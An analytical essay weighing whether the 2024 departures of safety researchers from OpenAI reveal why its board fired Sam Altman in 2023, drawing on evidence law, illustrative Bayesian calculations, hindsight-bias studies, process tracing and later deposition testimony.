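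It also matters what the decision-makers knew. JD Supra's *Don’t Make a Habit of it, but Sometimes, Ignorance IS Bliss* describes a worker who said he had lost his job for complaining about discrimination. He had complained to the general manager, but he lost his case because he couldn't show that the supervisors who acted against him knew about the complaint. Similarly, Kokotajlo's worries before November 2023 can help explain the firing only if the directors had heard of them or had noticed the same problems themselves.

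### Common causes and lasting habits

An event that came too late to be a motive can still be evidence of one. If two people fall ill after sharing a dish, the second illness is evidence about what caused the first, even if it starts hours later, because the dish probably caused both. Similarly, OpenAI's neglect of safety could have led both the directors to fire Altman in 2023 and the researchers to resign in 2024.

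The 2024 departures are evidence of the board's motive only if OpenAI was already neglecting safety before the vote, the directors knew about it, and it influenced their decision. The departures provide some evidence of the neglect, but almost none that the directors knew of it or acted on it.

A later event can also reveal a lasting disposition. Someone who lies repeatedly in 2024 was probably not scrupulously honest in 2023. But as the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Zobel* (2026) explains, Rule 404(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence forbids using a person's other acts to show bad character and then arguing that the person acted in character on the occasion in question. The judges accept that such evidence is relevant, but common-law courts excluded it because they thought it would "weigh too much with the jury". Rule 404(b) does let lawyers use other acts to prove motive, intent or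 knowledge.

The D.C. Circuit considered evidence of later acts in *United States v. Latney* (1997). The government had charged Gregory Latney with helping to sell crack cocaine in September 1994, based partly on a video of him driving his blue Lincoln Continental. His lawyer suggested that he was a bystander. Eight months after the sale, police found more than 250 grams of crack at his home and more in the same car. The judges held that the jury could hear about this as evidence of what Latney had known and intended in 1994. They acknowledged that he might have entered the drug trade after the sale, but said that this affected the weight of the evidence, not its relevance.

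The judges in Latney's case gave a reason for treating later evidence as weaker than earlier evidence. If a man knew how to make crack in 1995, he almost certainly still knew in 1996, because people don't forget such things. If he knew in 1997, he may have known in 1996, but he may also have learned in between. OpenAI could likewise have started neglecting safety after November 2023, since it had replaced most of its board and brought back a chief executive who had just beaten his critics.

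*The Misuse of Rule 404(b) on the Issue of Intent in the Federal Courts* disputes the distinction the judges relied on. It argues that a defendant's earlier drug use shows intent in the latest drug incident only if we assume an unchanging pattern of behavior, which is still the character inference. It extends the criticism to employment cases, where plaintiffs use an employer's other acts to show a discriminatory mindset. The objection is fair, and it applies to Marcus's argument that Altman's later double-dealing confirms what the board saw, because that argument assumes Altman behaved much the same way before and after he was fired over doubts about his honesty.

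Latney's case also involved one man's acts at two times. Sutskever's departure is the only one that fits this pattern, because only he had also voted to fire Altman. Leike's resignation is evidence about his own priorities and about OpenAI, but not directly about the dispositions of Toner, McCauley or D'Angelo.

### A worked example

We can use Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to see how much the departures could change our minds. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that exactly one of the safety, candor and management explanations is true, and that we think all three equally probable before considering the departures. We then estimate how likely a wave of safety departures would have been under each explanation.

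Suppose the chance of the 2024 departures was 0.6 if the directors acted over safety, 0.5 if they acted over candor and 0.3 if they acted over management. If the three explanations were equally likely beforehand, the revised probability of each is its figure divided by the total of the three, 1.4. For safety, that is 0.6 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.43.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of the departures | After | Chance, second version | After, second version |
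|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Candor | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Management | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

In the first version, the probability of the safety explanation rises by ten percentage points. That makes it the most likely of the three, but still below 50%. The second version allows that a failed attempt to remove Altman might have driven safety researchers out whatever the directors' reasons were. The departures are then nearly as probable under the other two explanations, so the probability of the safety explanation rises by only three points.

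The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under a rival. Between safety and candor, the ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, in the first version. It is close to 1 because we would expect the departures almost as much if Altman had been lying to the board about safety reviews as if the board had fired him over safety. Someone who thinks that researchers are even quicker to leave a dishonest boss than a reckless one should put the ratio below 1 and count the departures as evidence against the safety explanation.

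The ratio could be this low even if the departures were strong evidence that OpenAI neglected safety. Suppose the departures had a 0.8 chance of happening if OpenAI was already neglecting safety in 2023, and a 0.2 chance if it was not. They would then be four times as likely with neglect as without it.

Suppose the chance of neglect was two-thirds if the directors acted over safety, one-half if they acted over candor, and one-sixth if they acted over management. Neglect isn't certain even under the safety explanation, because the directors could have been mistaken. The chance of the departures under the safety explanation is then two-thirds of 0.8 plus one-third of 0.2, or 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.5 for candor and 0.3 for management, as in the first version. So the departures favor the claim that the fears were accurate by four to one, but they favor safety over candor as the directors'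 motive by only 1.2 to one.

### Ten resignations with one cause

Many resignations can add up to strong evidence, even if each is weak evidence alone, provided they are independent. If ten people leave and we apply the figures from the first version to each resignation separately, we raise 1.2 to the tenth power and get a safety-to-candor ratio of about 6.2. The safety explanation would then have a probability of 0.86.

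The multiplication is valid only if, once we know the directors' motive, one person's resignation doesn't change the probability that the next person will resign. That is clearly false at OpenAI. The researchers had the same managers and shortage of compute, and many of them worked on the same team. Anyone who knew that Leike had resigned over the company's priorities would have expected more exits, whatever the directors had been thinking six months earlier.

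Suppose instead that the ten people's decisions to leave had one shared cause, whether OpenAI was neglecting safety, and were otherwise independent. Ten exits would then make neglect practically certain. But the exits are evidence only of neglect, which was two-thirds probable under the safety explanation and one-half probable under the candor explanation. However many people resign, they can therefore favor the safety explanation by a ratio of at most two-thirds to one-half, or about 1.33. The probability of the safety explanation is then 0.50 instead of 0.86.

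Even this model overstates the departures' weight as evidence. People also leave because their friends have left, or because a departing manager offers them a job, so ten exits are weaker evidence of neglect than ten separate decisions would be. Getting beyond 1.33 requires a different kind of evidence, such as evidence of what the directors knew.

### Judging 2023 after learning about 2024

Anyone who chooses numbers for such a calculation today already knows that the researchers left. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how such knowledge affects judgment. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

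In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the event had ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different one of four possible endings as true, so most of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

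Students who did not know how the war ended gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all 24, students thought an ending more probable if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He also expressed the effect as a likelihood ratio, which averaged 1.96. A distortion near that size could easily outweigh a ratio of 1.2.

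Knowing the ending also changed which details seemed important. Fischhoff asked students to rate each detail's relevance on a seven-point scale. Students who had read that the British won gave 5.78 on average to the detail that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.11. Readers who know about the departures may similarly attach too much importance to every mention of safety from November 2023, including the word "specific" in Shear's postscript.

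In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the supposed ending and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who really didn't know. In the third, he asked 94 students to guess how other students who hadn't been told the ending had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't.

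This last task is the closest to what commentators attempted in 2024, when they knew OpenAI had lost its safety researchers and tried to work out what the directors had seen earlier. The comparison is only suggestive, because Fischhoff's students judged outcomes rather than motives. But a commentator who thinks the trouble at OpenAI was obvious in 2023 will readily assume that the directors saw it, and then that they acted on it.

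Fischhoff acknowledged that people can learn from an outcome. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars may reasonably rate the Gurkhas' chances higher after they win another. It is equally reasonable to conclude from the many departures in 2024 that OpenAI was more troubled in 2023 than one had thought. But it would be a mistake to assume that the directors knew in 2023 what became known only later.

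Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a fairly large difference of 0.6 standard deviations. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, also found the effect, both between different people and in the same people's judgments at different times. Hindsight bias is probably real, but the two failures make the exact size Fischhoff found less reliable.

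In his retrospective *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their past perspectives might reduce it. For the firing, that means going back to what the directors wrote and heard before anyone resigned.

### Grading the departures as evidence

Political scientists often have to explain a single event, such as a war or a change of policy, from incomplete records. One method is process tracing, which uses evidence from within a case to decide between rival explanations. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests that build on Stephen Van Evera's 1997 work. The tests differ in whether a true explanation has to pass and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

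| Test | Must a true explanation pass? | Does passing confirm it? | Example for the safety explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Safety researchers resigned after the firing |
| Hoop | Yes | No | The directors knew of a safety problem before they voted |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Directors wrote before the vote that Altman had to go because he was releasing unsafe models (hypothetical) |
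| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Complete and honest minutes give safety as the reason for the vote (hypothetical) |

The safety explanation passes the hoop test because Toner learned before the vote that two GPT-4 enhancements lacked the approval Altman had claimed for them. But the same incident also means the candor explanation passes its own hoop test, which requires that the directors had caught Altman saying something untrue.

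The departures are weak evidence that the directors fired Altman over safety. If nobody had left in 2024, safety could still have been the motive, since researchers who agreed with the directors might have stayed for the models, the money or the chance to improve things from within. The departures don't confirm that motive either, because researchers had good reason to leave a company whose chief executive had misled his board about safety reviews, even if the directors objected mainly to being misled.

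Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a story in which Sherlock Holmes investigates the death of a racehorse's trainer. Holmes learns that some sheep nearby have gone lame, and infers that the trainer had been practicing on them the delicate cut he planned to use to injure the horse. The sheep played no part in the man's death, but their lameness makes Holmes's account of it more plausible. Collier calls this an auxiliary outcome, a side effect we would expect if the explanation is right, and says that such evidence is generally a straw in the wind. The departures are similar, because if neglect of safety was serious enough to turn the directors against Altman, it should have upset the safety researchers too.

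Holmes concludes that the horse killed the trainer largely from straw-in-the-wind clues, and Collier agrees that several such clues can make a strong case. But Holmes also rules out the human suspects, and only one suspect could have struck the fatal blow. Nobody can rule out the candor explanation in the same way, and proving it wouldn't rule out safety, because the board could have fired Altman for both reasons. In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can overlap or be true together. The worked example leaves out this possibility by assuming that exactly one explanation is true.

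Collier also warns that the strength of evidence depends on what the investigator assumes. A surgical knife found with the dead trainer is a smoking gun if we think it extraordinary for him to carry one, but only a straw in the wind if we think it a little odd. Salib came close to treating the departures as a smoking gun for the claim that OpenAI had abandoned safety, but only because he assumed that researchers like Leike would leave for no other reason. Without that assumption, the departures are weaker evidence for the claim.

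Individual departures could have been stronger evidence of motive. When Sutskever resigned, he praised the company and did not mention his vote against Altman. If he had instead said that he voted that way over unsafe releases, and that nothing had improved, his statement would have come close to proving the motive for his own vote.

### What the departures add to direct evidence

Indirect evidence of a motive is most useful when there is no direct evidence. For simplicity, this example leaves out the management explanation and treats the safety and candor explanations as equally probable at the start. If the departures were 1.2 times as likely under the safety explanation as under the candor explanation, they would raise the probability of the safety explanation from 50 percent to about 55 percent.

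Now suppose reliable messages from before the vote had already made candor twenty times as probable as safety. The safety explanation would start at 4.8 percent, and the same departures would raise it to 5.7 percent. The departures would be equally strong evidence, but they would change hardly anyone's mind. If the messages had strongly favored safety instead, the departures would also add very little to a nearly complete case.

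Direct evidence of neglect can even make the departures worthless for choosing between explanations. In the worked example, the departures are connected with the directors' motive only through OpenAI's neglect of safety in 2023. If a trustworthy internal report from October 2023 had already established that neglect, we would learn nothing more about the motive from people later leaving because of it. The ratio between safety and candor would fall from 1.2 to exactly 1.

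How much the departures matter depends on how far we can trust the direct evidence. Toner, for example, was under attack when she denied that the directors had wanted to slow OpenAI down. A reader who discounts her denial will start with a more open mind about the motive, so the departures will make more difference. But they can't show whether she was telling the truth, because Leike and Kokotajlo would have had their own reasons to leave either way.

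### One decision by four people

"The board's motive" must refer in some way to the motives of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could each have had a different reason. We might say that the firing was about safety if all four acted mainly over safety, if most of them did, or if Altman would have kept his job without the votes of those who did. The last standard is easy to meet because the directors needed all four votes, so a motive that decided even one of them was necessary for the result.

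Two people could agree about each director's motives and still disagree about whether "the board" fired Altman over safety, if they differ on how many directors must have had that motive. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the four directors had a 60 percent chance of having acted mainly over safety, independently of the others. The chance that all four did is then 13 percent, the chance that at least three did is 48 percent, and the chance that at least one did is 97 percent.

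The directors did not really decide independently, since they had discussed Altman for weeks and presumably influenced one another. If they had all come to share one view, the three percentages would be much closer together. People who say that the board fired Altman over safety usually seem to mean that most of the directors voted to fire him for that reason, and this is also the most useful standard. A worry that decided one vote out of four was necessary for the firing, but calling it the board's reason would be misleading.

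Each director may also have had more than one motive. In *McKennon*, the U.S. Supreme Court discussed this problem by looking back at *Mt. Healthy*, its earlier decision about an employee allegedly fired for both a lawful and an unlawful reason. The Court had ruled that the employee could not win if the lawful reason alone would have been enough, partly because it is so difficult to disentangle two motives that both contributed. That is a sensible way to settle a lawsuit, but it doesn't establish which motives contributed to a decision. Worries about safety may still have influenced a director who would have voted against Altman over his honesty alone.

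A director's later actions are evidence mainly about that director's own vote. By the reasoning in Latney's case, the essay that Toner and McCauley published in May 2024 is better evidence of their motives than any researcher's resignation, because they wrote it and had voted to fire Altman. But their complaint in the essay about the oversight of safety protocols concerned both safety and candor. Neither the departures nor the arguments about them include a comparable statement from D'Angelo.

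The four directors jointly announced one reason for firing Altman, that he had not been consistently candid. Their statement is good evidence of what they were all willing to say in public, but people who agree on a decision for different reasons often settle on the one reason that none of them objects to.

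## Did the failed firing itself cause the departures?

Safety researchers left OpenAI after its board tried and failed to remove Altman, and may have left because of that failure. The more it contributed to their departures, the weaker those departures are as evidence of why the board fired him.

### Two accounts and what they predict

In the common-cause account, OpenAI's turn from research and safety toward selling products led the directors to fire Altman and later led the researchers to resign. Thezvi quotes a version of this account that the entrepreneur Arthur Breitman offered when Sutskever and Leike left. Breitman's default explanation was "a culture and priority shift" that left teams without staff or chips. He had low confidence that it was correct, but high confidence that outsiders could not reasonably make a much better guess.

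According to the aftermath account, the failed firing led to the departures. Three directors lost their seats, and Altman returned with fewer people able to restrain him. Employees who worried about AI then stopped trusting the company and left.

| | If a shift toward products caused both events | If the failed firing caused the departures |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Complaints and exits begin before November 2023 | Few exits before the firing, then a jump |
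| Who leaves | Safety researchers, whichever side they took in the crisis | People who had backed the board or relied on it |
| What they complain of | Compute, releases and priorities | The new board, Altman's power and lost trust |

Both accounts could be true of the same person. Someone who had been unhappy for years might have left because of the failed firing, in which case it affected when they left but perhaps not whether they did.

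### Trouble before the firing

OpenAI had already lost a group of safety leaders by early 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation used Dario Amodei's own notes to describe the period before they left. The blogger thezvi quotes the main passages in *OpenAI #16*.

The quarrel was over a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another laboratory, and help it instead, if that laboratory came close to AGI first. While OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment in 2019, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this promise at the top, and Altman agreed to keep it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember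 this.

Months later, Altman told the Amodeis he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying anything, and Altman then denied making the accusation. Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".

The failed firing can't have caused these exits, which came about two years before ChatGPT, so OpenAI was losing safety researchers well before it had a hit product. But the quarrel fits the common-cause account less well than it seems to. Amodei complained that a commercial deal weakened a safety promise, and also that Altman denied what was in the contract. He concluded in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the New Yorker's reporters found "an accumulation of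 alleged deceptions and manipulations" in papers that Amodei and Sutskever had compiled years apart. If there was a common cause, it may have been distrust of Altman more than a shift toward products. In that case, the earlier exits support the candor explanation at least as much as the safety explanation.

Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival and has a strong motive to remember Altman unfavorably. His notes are better evidence than his memory would be because he wrote them before he had a rival company to promote, though he still chose what to write down.

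Worried researchers also had good reason to stay as long as threatening to quit could change a decision, as it once had. Some years before the firing, OpenAI's executives discussed getting governments to compete to fund the company, an idea that one junior researcher thought "completely fucking insane". The executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, thought Altman gave more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says the idea was never serious.

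Complaints about safety reviews also reached the board before it fired Altman. As McCauley was leaving a meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India, Microsoft's unapproved test there. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the New Yorker that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". So at least two employees were unhappy about an incident that also troubled a director. The common-cause account depends on this kind of overlap, though Altman's silence about the test may have troubled McCauley more than the missing review.

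Leike later called the Superalignment team "a pretty effective retention tool", which suggests that some researchers were already restless when Altman proposed it in the spring of 2023. When Leike complained to Murati about the team's lack of compute, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If Murati was right, the firing may have worsened the shortage, as most of Kahn's sources said, rather than caused it. The team's researchers also claimed that OpenAI kept the better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

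Kokotajlo, who was also thinking of leaving before the board crisis, told Goldman that "in retrospect, I should have just done it".

### What changed after Altman returned

Before any safety researcher had resigned, some observers expected the new board to be weaker. *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, a Scientific American opinion piece on Altman's reinstatement, described the nonprofit's board as "entirely subordinate to Altman" and the new OpenAI as "laser-focused on growth". The writer thought Altman had wanted growth at all costs before the board fired him. On that view, the failed firing removed a restraint on Altman but didn't change what he wanted.

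Later reporting partly bears this out. Platformer described the new directors in 2024 as "more business-minded" and wrote that they had stood by Altman through questions about his outside business dealings. By 2026, the New Yorker had found that Altman's allies filled the board, according to Tech Brew. But Taylor, one of the incoming directors, did write of the company's central role in the "development and safety" of AI, in a message to staff that OpenAI published, and he promised to listen to employees. Toner wished the new board all the best in her resignation post, but departing directors are expected to say that.

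Kokotajlo's testimony best supports the view that the aftermath of the failed firing caused the departures, because he said the change of board settled his decision to leave. He felt that Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then and that people who worked on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". He couldn't see behind the scenes, so he is a poor source on what Altman was actually doing, but his decision to leave depended on his impressions.

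Leike also had a new grievance, over what Altman told people about safety. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported Altman's plan for a chip company that would need trillions of dollars, which was how many employees first heard of it. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Leike sent him a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. Leike resigned three months later, although his resignation thread didn't mention Altman.

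Altman's colleagues were complaining about his honesty before the failed firing. Amodei made a complaint very similar to this one in 2019, as the directors did in 2023. So although we would expect this sort of grievance if trust collapsed after the firing, the firing can't have started the complaints. One of the people who spoke to Vox also described a gradual "loss of belief" that OpenAI meant what it said, which the events of a single week in November can't fully explain.

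It is hard to tell from the timing of the exits whether the failed firing caused them. In the post where he counted seven exits in six months, thezvi wrote both that departures had "accelerated" after the attempted firing and that they continued "a longstanding pattern". Either could be true, but he gave no count for an equivalent period before the firing. Departures from the Superalignment team can't provide one, because the team had existed for only four months when the board acted.

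Some of the people who left didn't work on technical safety. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2024, OpenAI also lost its head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives, its head of social impact and a vice president in charge of personnel. A shift away from safety research wouldn't obviously drive out a personnel manager, so these exits fit the aftermath account a little better. But large companies often lose executives, and none of the three publicly linked their departure to the firing.

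### Which later leavers wanted the board to resign?

In a simple version of the aftermath account, the board's supporters left because their side had lost. We can test this by looking at what the employees who later left did during the crisis. The best record is the letter that demanded Altman's return, along with a list of 702 signers that appeared while people were still adding their names.

| Later leaver | Position in November 2023 | Left OpenAI |
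|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Voted to fire Altman, then signed | May 2024 |
| Mira Murati | Signed | September 2024 |
| Rosie Campbell | Signed | November 2024 |
| Steven Bills, safety researcher | Signed | By August 2024 |
| Jan Leike | Not among the 702, but called on the board to resign | May 2024 |
| Jeffrey Wu, safety researcher | Not among the 702 | By August 2024 |
| William Saunders | Not among the 702 | February 2024 |

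The letter eventually had at least 747 signatures, so Leike, Wu or Saunders could have signed after the list appeared. Five of these seven people either signed the letter or publicly said they wanted the directors gone, so the simple version is wrong for most of them.

Leike's missing signature is no evidence that he had problems with Altman before the firing, because during the crisis he posted on X that he thought the board should resign, which was the letter's main demand. Fast Company Middle East noted the missing signature in 2024 and suggested that his problems with Altman went back to before the firing. He may well have had such problems by then, since he later wrote of disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders for "quite some time".

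Still, safety researchers may have been slower to sign than their colleagues. A 2023 OpenAI paper on using one AI model to explain the inner workings of another had ten authors. One had since left the company, and only five of the other nine were among the 702, compared with about 91 percent of all employees. If each of the nine had signed independently with that probability, the chance of five or fewer signing would be about half a percent. The four who were not on the list were Leike, Wu, Saunders and Leo Gao, and the first three had left OpenAI by late August 2024. At least two of the five who signed, Sutskever and Bills, had also left by then.

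This is weak evidence that people who hesitated over the letter were more likely to leave. Co-authors talk to one another, so they didn't decide independently, and nine people are too few to represent all of OpenAI's safety staff. And one of the four, Leike, was not on the board's side.

### Why they signed

In their letter, the employees mainly attacked the directors' conduct. According to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, they first criticized how the board had removed Altman and Brockman. Fortune (2023) reported that they also accused the directors of offering no evidence, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company. A dozen senior employees, including Sutskever, headed the letter, and VentureBeat reported that they said they had listened to the board's concerns and tried to cooperate. An employee could agree with all of these complaints and still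 think Altman careless or dishonest.

Campbell apparently signed a letter in support of Altman because she was worried about AI risk. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports her testimony that she had understood his return to be the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". She feared that its employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She gave this explanation two and a half years later as a witness for Musk, when it suited her to have had reservations. But the danger she described was real, because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs.

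Murati has given a similar reason. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers her remarks at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026. She said she had realized that the directors' decision could be catastrophic for the company and felt she had to act quickly. She thought OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. She had earlier said much the same as a witness in Musk's lawsuit, where she also admitted to concerns about Altman's leadership, but Toner testified that Murati had been watching to see which side would prevail without realizing that the outcome depended on her.

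Employees were also hearing more from one side than the other. In a deposition played in court in May 2026, McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were telling staff by phone that there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Her account is secondhand, and she was defending her own vote. But the directors had given staff almost no explanation, which gave an advantage to anyone who called them with one.

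Since people signed to save the company, we can't treat their signatures as votes of confidence in Altman, or their later departures as evidence that they changed their minds about him. A better version of the aftermath account, which doesn't assume that the people who left had supported the board, could also still be true. Campbell signed a demand that every director resign, but later worried that the new directors lacked the old directors' experience with safety. While the company seemed to be collapsing, she may not have thought about who would replace them.

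The causes varied from person to person. The failed firing was the main cause of Sutskever's departure, while Leike's complaints about priorities went back years. Kokotajlo was already close to leaving, and the new board prompted him to go. The failed firing probably made several people leave sooner, and may have led a few to leave who would otherwise have stayed. Only the discontent that predated the firing can help explain why the directors voted as they did, and it concerned Altman's honesty as well as OpenAI's priorities.

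### Departures without a boardroom crisis

If safety researchers often leave AI companies in ordinary times, we need neither account to explain some of the 2024 exits. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026. No one had tried to fire Anthropic's chief executive, and the company's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Sharma warned colleagues in a letter that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, not only from AI, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. He also described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic* reports that he planned to write poetry and "become invisible".

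In the same week, Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI over its decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Two more co-founders also left Musk's company, xAI, which had now lost half of its founders. The two said friendly goodbyes, but Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated exits or mass statements at leading AI companies since 2023. He names five people who left: Geoffrey Hinton from Google, Sutskever and Leike from OpenAI, and Sharma and Jacob Coxon from Anthropic. Only Sutskever and Leike had recently been through a boardroom crisis, so safety researchers can resign without one.

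But this list includes only exits that made the news. To estimate how often safety researchers leave, we would need to know how many each company employed and how many left each year. Still, seven exits in six months from a small part of one company looks unusual. Something specific to OpenAI probably contributed, whether the crisis, the neglect or both.

Coxon, who resigned in September 2026, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and several of Anthropic's own safety researchers publicly agreed with much of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's Alignment Science team. He put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, but he was still working there. People with similar worries can therefore make opposite decisions about leaving, so a worry about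 safety is often not enough to explain why someone left. At OpenAI, the loss of sympathetic directors may have been the deciding factor for some.

### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI kept breaking up teams after the crisis had passed. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved all seven members to other teams, Platformer reported. Joshua Achiam, who had led the team, became "chief futurist" and said the team's research was "wrapping up". The team's job had been to promote the company's mission, which differs considerably from technical research on controlling AI, so its closure only roughly parallels the end of Superalignment. OpenAI had also split up an alignment group before the firing, so such reorganizations are poor evidence that the firing changed anything.

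At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, replied that they had acted within the company's norms as they then stood. They denied leaking a story about less monitorable AI designs to The Information. Each also faced, or expected to face, a separate accusation:

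- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. He said he was told that the way he communicated with METR was the reason for his dismissal.
- Wang still had access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes.
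- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. He said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared, and that board members and senior executives knew of the work.

OpenAI did not accept Korbak's version. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct by the three and did not link their dismissal to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It did not disclose its specific reasons. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman in a letter to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the company punished a real breach or used one as a pretext. The same is true of its dismissal of Aschenbrenner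 in 2024.

Even if OpenAI did treat the three researchers unfairly, that would be weak evidence about 2023, because a company might do this whether it had neglected safety since before the firing or only since Altman's return. Almost three years had also passed since the firing. OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving the nonprofit with 26 percent of the company, and by then its models, staff and most of its directors had changed too.

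None of the three researchers seems to have been working at OpenAI in November 2023. Wang had been an intern in 2019 and came back in 2025. Their letter describes a company where, until the week of their dismissal, "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They were appealing to people inside OpenAI, so they had reason to be gracious about its past. But if their dismissal is evidence of how OpenAI behaved in 2023, so is their praise for its culture, which suggests the opposite.

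## What do the records of 2023 and later sworn testimony show about the motives?

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced evidence about the directors' motives beyond the departures themselves. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of it, including parts of the depositions that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley gave in 2025. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published in Heath's newsletter, excerpts these pages. A jury heard from all four witnesses in spring 2026.

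Some of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023, before anyone knew that the safety researchers would leave. The testimony came about two years later, when the witnesses knew about the departures and several had reputations or money to protect. Where the earlier documents and the later testimony disagree, the documents deserve more weight.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever opened his 52-page memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that he wrote it after he had made these accusations to the three outside directors in conversation and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would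 find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear".

Most of the episodes discussed in the deposition have nothing to do with AI risk. In a section of his memo called "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever described Altman setting Daniela Amodei against Murati. He also wrote that Altman had told him and Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another section is titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Sutskever also passed on a story that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior.

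One of Sutskever's older complaints about Altman fits the safety explanation especially poorly. Before Dario Amodei left to found Anthropic, he had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained in the memo that Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these conditions, and he testified that Altman should have rejected them outright. Part of his case for firing Altman was therefore that Altman had not been firm enough with one of OpenAI's leading safety advocates.

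One section near the front of the memo does concern a safety review. It is headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", meaning the deployment safety board and Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer. Sutskever alleged that Altman had misreported Kwon's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go through that board. The heading refers to the alleged lie and doesn't mention any danger from the model. When OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo had been through the review, he answered, "I don't know." He may have forgotten in the two years since, but a director whose main fear was unreviewed models would probably have made sure to find out.

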